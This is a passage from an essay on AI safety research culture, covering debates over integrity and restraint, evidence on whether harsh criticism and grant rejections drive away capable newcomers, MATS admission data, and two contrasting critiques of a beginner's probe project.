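Ngo wants to go further. In *What just happened?* he says anyone who hopes to improve the world needs enough integrity to sometimes move away from money, prestige or power. His examples include the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which made its research private by default because it worried about advancing AI capabilities. Yet he doesn't demand a clean record, and says he feels solidarity with anyone who is even open to alternatives to how the field works now. He holds alignment researchers to account because he thinks they take their effect on the world more seriously than any comparable group. Constantin would expect someone to talk this way when forming a stricter community out of a good one.

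Kulveit, apparently a founder of the Prague group that got no credit for holding back its ideas, agreed with much of this but thought Ngo underestimated how hard it is to live by. He pointed to one of Ngo's heroes, Daniel Kokotajlo, who became known for integrity because he joined OpenAI, left on principle and then warned the public with the authority of a former insider. In Kulveit's view, if Kokotajlo had been wiser, he would never have joined, and hardly anybody would have heard of him.

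Ngo answered that communities that give credit for restraint will achieve far more in the long run, so he thinks it is fine for them to stay smaller and leave out people who can't keep up the sacrifices. He wrote that he is trying to improve the field's best people, not change the whole field. Small groups can gain influence quickly, he added, as the early rationalists around LessWrong did.

A simple example shows when a smaller group does more good. Suppose that 80 of 100 members each do one unit of good, and the other 20 each undo h units. A strict rule removes 18 of the harmful members but also 40 of the helpful ones. The group's total goes from 80 − 20h to 40 − 2h, which is an improvement if h is greater than about 2.2. So Ngo can be right even if the rule removes more than twice as many good people as bad ones. But this assumes that the harmful members stop doing harm once they leave.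 If they continue elsewhere, the strict group has protected its reputation and its internal discussions, but the total harm in the world is the same and some of the good may be lost.

Ngo's historical example supports both sides. A few early rationalists started a field that now influences governments and the largest technology companies. But Ngo himself says that the founders of a new group would have to be better than Yudkowsky was at keeping newcomers from taking the money and prestige.

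Kulveit's deeper objection is that temptation changes what people believe. He thinks most people who take the money come to see the job as harmless or even helpful, rather than telling themselves that they are helping to kill everyone for a salary. Intelligence only gives them better justifications. A few people resist, often because their fear of catastrophe outweighs everything else they want. He compares them to someone who avoids sex for fear of hell, and doubts that they are in a good state to do original research. He would rather change the incentives than depend on self-sacrifice.

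If he is right, a strict rule that relies on members to judge their own compliance removes those who admit to themselves that they are breaking it and keeps those who have convinced themselves that they are not.

Someone in the thread, apparently John Wentworth, thought Kulveit was missing the mood. He said he could probably earn ten times as much in capabilities work, but he cared much more about not dying than about the money. Others pointed out that nearly everyone manages without a job at an AI company. That is a fair point about refusing a job, but Kulveit was mostly talking about people who want to stay in the field and have to watch less careful colleagues get the grants and attention. One man replied that he had left his job to help lead PauseAI Germany, which campaigns for a halt to AI development, and had almost no money. He felt that his well-paid friends were making a sacrifice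 and he wasn't. He also admitted that he might have to give up if his money ran out, much as Kulveit had predicted.

Ngo gained money and prestige at OpenAI and now recommends restraint, and he agreed that this should make people more sceptical of him and his advice. He also doubted that he could have persuaded his younger self without that experience. As evidence for Kulveit's side, he mentioned that Ben Hoffman had made similar criticisms years earlier and that the wider community had barely noticed him.

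Both want people to get credit for restraint, but anyone can claim to have held back a brilliant idea. A commenter suggested that researchers who have an idea they consider dangerous should publish a hash of it, a short code computed from the text that doesn't reveal its contents. If someone else published the idea later, the researchers could release their text to prove they had it first. Another person had considered this and decided against it because it would have taken a lot of work on something he had resolved not to do. To show that the idea was any good, he would have had to write it up properly and perhaps run experiments.

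## Newcomers who are discouraged, and newcomers who are misled

Ngo and Christiano can answer their critics in public, and people will read the answers. A student whose first project gets the same treatment may just go and do something else. The argument for going easier on beginners runs:

1. Beginners' work is nearly always weak.
2. Nobody can tell early on which beginners will become good.
3. Harsh verdicts make some of them leave.
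4. Some of those who leave would have become good.

If all four are true, the field loses some good researchers because of harsh verdicts. Such verdicts could still do more good than harm, because they also free people who would never have become good at safety research to do other work.

Suppose five in every 100 beginners would be good researchers after three years of trying, and harsh criticism drives out 20 of the 100 regardless of ability. On average, the field loses one good researcher. If she would have had a 20-year career after those three years, the 20 people who left have 80 years between them for other things (three years for each of the other 19, and 23 for her). The criticism does net harm if a year of her research is worth more than four years of those other things. If only five years of her research would have come in time to matter, and her later years are left out of both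 sides of the comparison, the 20 people have 65 years for other things, and a year of her research has to be worth more than 13 of them.

### What a first year reveals

*The Alignment Community Is Culturally Broken* (2022) is a LessWrong post by someone who was dropping out of Stanford to work on alignment. The author had just read a post about buying time before dangerous AI arrives, and took it to mean that people above some level of ability should stay in alignment research and everyone else should do something different. The author objected that people can improve, and that nobody who has watched a researcher work for a year should be very confident about how good she will be. One reader replied that the earlier post hadn't told weak researchers to stop.

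At a workshop in 2015, a senior member of the community told another reader outright that they were probably not smart enough for alignment, and in particular not good enough at maths. The reader had been studying maths and computer science for about two hours a day for almost seven months. Other senior people encouraged them to continue, and in 2017 the one who had discouraged them admitted to having been wrong. The reader added that they hadn't yet done much impressive alignment research, so although the senior member changed their mind, the story doesn't show that the first judgment was false.

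The premise that early work is weak has mostly secondhand support. A commenter under the same post had heard from researchers that it is hard to judge less than six months of someone's work, and that one to two years is more realistic. According to this commenter, John Wentworth thinks people have to get through about five years' worth of bad ideas before they have any that might be good. Kidd also says that producing researchers takes a long time and that many people drop out. But the Anthropic fellow with the jailbreak defence didn't need five years, and some of the students Bergal mentioned needed less than one. The premise is probably truer of people looking for a new theory than of people running experiments under a good supervisor.

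The five-year figure also poses a problem for the complaint's author, who was leaving university because time seemed so short. It is a reason to be patient with beginners, but anyone who expects decisive events in three years could take it as a reason not to start.

There is better evidence on whether ability is hard to judge. An unsigned analysis of admissions data from MATS (2026) compared what the programme knew about applicants with how mentors later rated those it admitted. A timed coding test helped predict who got in, but in three rounds of admissions it had almost no correlation with mentors' later ratings. MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* found that all the recorded features of an application together explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings in three successive rounds, with 55 to 67 fellows in each calculation. With 57 people, five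 random numbers per person would explain about 9% of the variation, so the 8% is no better than chance.

These figures cover only people whom MATS had already chosen. If MATS admits nobody who is hopeless at programming, the figures can't show whether a programming test would have screened such people out. The ratings are also a doubtful measure of ability, because mentors' scores on four separate qualities mostly reflected one overall impression. The analysis suggests that selectors can identify the people least likely to succeed but are largely guessing when they rank the best. Even their ability to identify the least promising is untested, because no mentor rated the people MATS turned away.

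One commenter on the 2022 post defended strict filters by pointing to exceptional people. If the best general is worth 1,000 good ones, an army should focus on finding him rather than on training the rest, but not if he is worth only three. This argument holds if the filter can recognise him. In the example with 100 beginners, criticism drove people out regardless of ability, and in that case a factor of 1,000 would be an overwhelming reason to keep everybody. Another commenter drew a comparison with medicine, but medicine at least has exams with published pass marks, while nobody has checked how well offhand remarks at workshops filter people.

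### Scientists who just missed a grant

Nobody seems to have studied what happens to beginners in AI safety after their work is judged harshly. The closest evidence is about scientists who narrowly missed getting a grant.

Wang, Jones and Wang (2019), in *Early-career setback and future career impact*, studied applications for the NIH's main research grant between 1990 and 2005, which was worth an average of $1.3 million over five years. They compared 561 junior scientists who scored just above the funding line with 623 who scored just below it. The two groups had looked alike beforehand on all 11 characteristics the study checked, including publications, citations and the reputation of their institutions, so which side of the line a scientist fell on was close to luck.

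A near miss made a scientist 12.6 percentage points more likely to disappear from the NIH system for good within ten years. But among those who stayed, the near-miss scientists did better than the winners. Over the next five years, 16.1% of their papers were among the 5% most cited in their field and year, compared with 13.3% of the winners' papers. They published about as many papers per person as the winners, with less NIH money.

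These two effects roughly cancel out. If 80 of every 100 winners stayed active, about 67 of every 100 near misses did, and at those rates the near misses would have written about 2% more highly cited papers in total than the winners. So a field can lose people to early setbacks without losing much of its best work.

Harsh criticism would be easier to defend if setbacks made people stronger. Wang and colleagues thought this was at least part of the explanation, because the near misses still came out ahead after they removed the least successful winners until both groups had lost equal shares. Traag, Brady and colleagues (2025) are more doubtful. In *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding*, they repeated the comparison across 14 funding programmes and suggest that unsuccessful applicants tend to come back only when their recent papers have done well. Those who return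 would then look impressive even if they learned nothing from rejection. A reviewer of the study added that the whole effect seems to come from one of its six funders.

A British study, *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*, gives another reason for doubt. Overall, winning an early medical grant led to more research income later but made no other difference to academic output. However, women who won a grant improved their citations and influence more than women who did not win one.

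The evidence that rejection stops people from trying again is firmer. Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018), in *The Matthew effect in science funding*, studied a Dutch grant for recent PhDs with a strict cut-off. Among those just above the line, 59% later applied for the next grant up, compared with 40% of those just below it. Departures from academia or the country did not explain the gap. Eventually 26% of the narrow winners won the second grant, compared with 10% of the narrow losers.

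Not applying explains roughly a third to a half of that gap, provided the losers who held back were as good as those who applied. Among those who applied, a quarter of the losers and 44% of the winners were successful. If another 19 in every 100 losers had applied and done as well as the other losers, the share with a second grant would have risen from 10% to about 15%. If those extra applicants had succeeded at the winners' rate, it would have reached 18%.

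This supports the fourth premise fairly well. Publications and citations showed no jump at the cut-off, either before the first grant or after it, so the applicants just below the cut-off were about as good as those just above. Yet many of those just below did not enter the next competition.

The studies make it plausible that harsh verdicts drive away capable beginners, but their percentages don't apply directly, because being refused a grant differs from being told that one's work is useless. A refusal takes away money, and Bol and colleagues think that lack of resources explains part of the drop in applications, along with discouragement. A rude comment takes away no one's salary, so it could have a smaller effect. But it could also discourage people more. A scientist who misses a grant by one place has good reason to think that she belongs in the field and can try again next year, whereas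 someone who hears "You're not smart enough for this" is being told that trying again is pointless. The scientists in both studies also had doctorates and publications to set against one bad result, while a beginner may have only the project that someone has just condemned.

### Refusals and insults

Most newcomers to AI safety will never hear anyone call their work safetywashing, but they will get rejection emails. MATS accepted a third of applicants in summer 2022, its first round of open applications. According to MATS's *B2 — Stream–applicant matching*, roughly 2,200 people applied for its *Summer 2026* programme, the largest it had run. Of these, 1,059 reached the last stage, about 120 received offers and 108 accepted. About 95% of applicants got no offer, and they would have been disappointed however kindly people spoke to them.

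In December 2025, one applicant, yeedrag (2025), reported in *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* spending 22 hours applying to MATS without getting an offer. This included 13 hours on applications to individual mentors and three on a work test. If each of the roughly 940 people who reached the last stage in summer 2026 without getting an offer had also spent 22 hours, the total would be about ten years of full-time work.

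yeedrag also applied to SPAR, a programme that matches newcomers with mentors for research projects, and received an email rejecting them from every project. Two of the mentors who had interviewed them then got in touch to ask whether they had got in, and were surprised to hear that they hadn't. There had been a misunderstanding about how selection worked. yeedrag spoke to the organisers and joined the programme, which accepted about 18% of applicants that round. Without those two messages, yeedrag might reasonably have concluded that neither mentor wanted them.

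Nobody has measured how much discouragement comes from critics and how much from the shortage of programme places, but the shortage must affect far more people. If one in ten of the applicants MATS rejected in summer 2026 gave up on the field, that would be about 200 people from one round of one programme. Critics would have to drive out half of 400 beginners to match that. Public criticism may also deter some readers from ever applying, and nobody counts them.

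An acceptance rate of 5% also exaggerates how closed the field is, because people apply to several programmes. Someone with a 10% chance at each of five would have a 41% chance of getting into at least one if the decisions were independent. The real chance is lower because the programmes look for similar things. References from AI safety organisations carried particular weight in MATS's admissions, for example. Alex Altair, who was recruiting for a small research team, told Transformer that it is much easier to take somebody he already knows, because he has to vet a stranger. Newcomers without contacts are therefore at a disadvantage even if nobody has criticised them harshly.

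People who had applied to MATS before did better than first-time applicants. MATS's *Part B — 10.0 process & design questions* reports that mentors ranked 86 of 567 returning applicants (15%) as candidates for a place, compared with 102 of 1,633 new applicants (6%). Part of that gap exists because the most discouraged people didn't reapply. Even so, a rejection from MATS is a poor reason for applicants to conclude that they will never get in.

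Programmes could say so in the rejection email. Bol and colleagues suggest that funders tell unsuccessful applicants how close they came, which takes almost no effort. A reviewer of the study by Traag and colleagues observed, from anecdote, that researchers often take a single rejection to mean the whole agency dislikes their work, when different reviewers will probably read the next application. MATS already knows which stage each applicant reached, and it put about 63 people on a waiting list for summer 2026. Anyone on that list has much better reason to apply again than someone who failed the first screening, and both deserve to know how far they got.

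### Years spent on the wrong thing

Encouraging newcomers can also harm them. One commenter on the 2022 post wrote that they had lacked the ability to be a good alignment researcher and wished they had given up sooner. They were now happy in a relaxed, well-paid job in practical machine learning. They wanted the field's advice pages to say that people below a certain level shouldn't even try, though they weren't sure they would have believed it. They also complained that these pages consider what the cause needs as well as what is good for the reader, whereas ordinary career advice is about getting a good job without burning out.

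Someone asked whether the obstacle had been money or a feeling of not being good enough. The difference matters because a person who ran out of funding was held back by a shortage of places, and a franker mentor wouldn't have helped much. But the complaint about advice is fair in either case, because courses need students and mentors need assistants, so both gain when a doubtful newcomer stays another year.

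Interpretability is an example. In 2024, Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, who study language models at universities, explained part of its popularity: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." Transformer reports that researchers in their field are frustrated with eager trainees who don't follow the academic literature and so rediscover existing methods. Google DeepMind has since pulled back from some of its interpretability work. A student who joined because of the enthusiasm may have learned a lot, but nobody had told her how uncertain the enthusiasts were.

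A commenter on *What just happened?* described junior people who took up AI control without Redwood's reasons for it. They were misled in a similar way. A copied project looks promising from outside because it resembles respected work, and a kind reviewer will probably praise the resemblance. Someone who doesn't know why the original mattered can't notice when those reasons stop applying, or when her own version leaves out what made the original valuable. She would have lost less time if somebody had asked her in the first week to explain why Redwood was doing this.

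The pressure to stay can also come from fear. One commenter on the 2022 post described people who believe both that the world will end unless they help and that they aren't good enough to help. They can't take a day off, because nothing else seems to matter, and they can't feel that their work is worth anything. Telling them everybody is needed strengthens the first belief, and telling them they lack talent strengthens the second. Another commenter worried much less about people who are excited by the research, even if they aren't very good at it yet, than about people who do it only out of obligation. The excited ones may improve, and if they don't, they will at least have enjoyed themselves.

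Newcomers could find out which group they belong to by treating their first attempt as a trial. One commenter thought a month was enough to learn whether they enjoy the work, but by the estimates above, it takes at least six months to learn whether they are good at it. An honest programme would tell people both figures, along with its admission rate and how many of its alumni were still looking for work a year later. This would usefully discourage some people from applying.

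### Two replies to the same project

Suppose a student spends eight weeks on her first project, training a probe (a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity) to tell when a small language model is processing a false sentence. The probe is right 92% of the time on sentences about capital cities. The project is weak, and she gives it an inflated title that presents it as a step towards detecting deception in advanced AI.

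One critic writes: "This is safetywashing. You put deception in the title to get into a fellowship. Nobody who cared about the risk would spend two months on capital cities."

Another writes, "Your probe separates true sentences from false ones, which isn't the same as detecting lies, because a model can say something false by mistake. To reduce the risk from deception, the probe would have to work when the model knows the right answer and gives a different one. You could test this by finding 100 questions the model answers correctly, giving it a reason to answer them wrongly, and checking whether the probe can tell those answers from honest mistakes. If the probe does no better than chance, I would take deception out of the title."

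The first critic may be right about the fellowship, but he can't know that from the write-up. He would need to be fairly sure before saying it, for the reasons about thresholds given in the discussion of purity tests. He also hasn't found the mistake, so a sincere student learns only that he despises her, and an insincere one learns to choose a less obvious title.

The second critic is harder on the work. She says the main claim has no support, and she doesn't soften this by calling the student talented. But the student can test the objection in about two weeks, and the result will be useful either way. If the probe fails, the student can publish a short note that saves somebody else the eight weeks. The critic's reply also works on an insincere author, who can't produce the result by sounding concerned.

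Such replies take up the time of busy people. Spending half an hour on each of the 940 unsuccessful finalists at MATS would take about 470 hours, or just under five hours for each of its 100 mentors. That is a lot to ask of volunteers, though much less than the time the applicants put in. A programme could start with its waiting list, which would take only about 30 hours in total.

A critic who always suggests a next step can end up never saying no. If the student's third project has the same gap between what she measured and what she claims, the second critic should say she wouldn't fund a fourth and explain what result would change her mind. The student may find that harder to hear than the insult, but she can check it against her own three write-ups.
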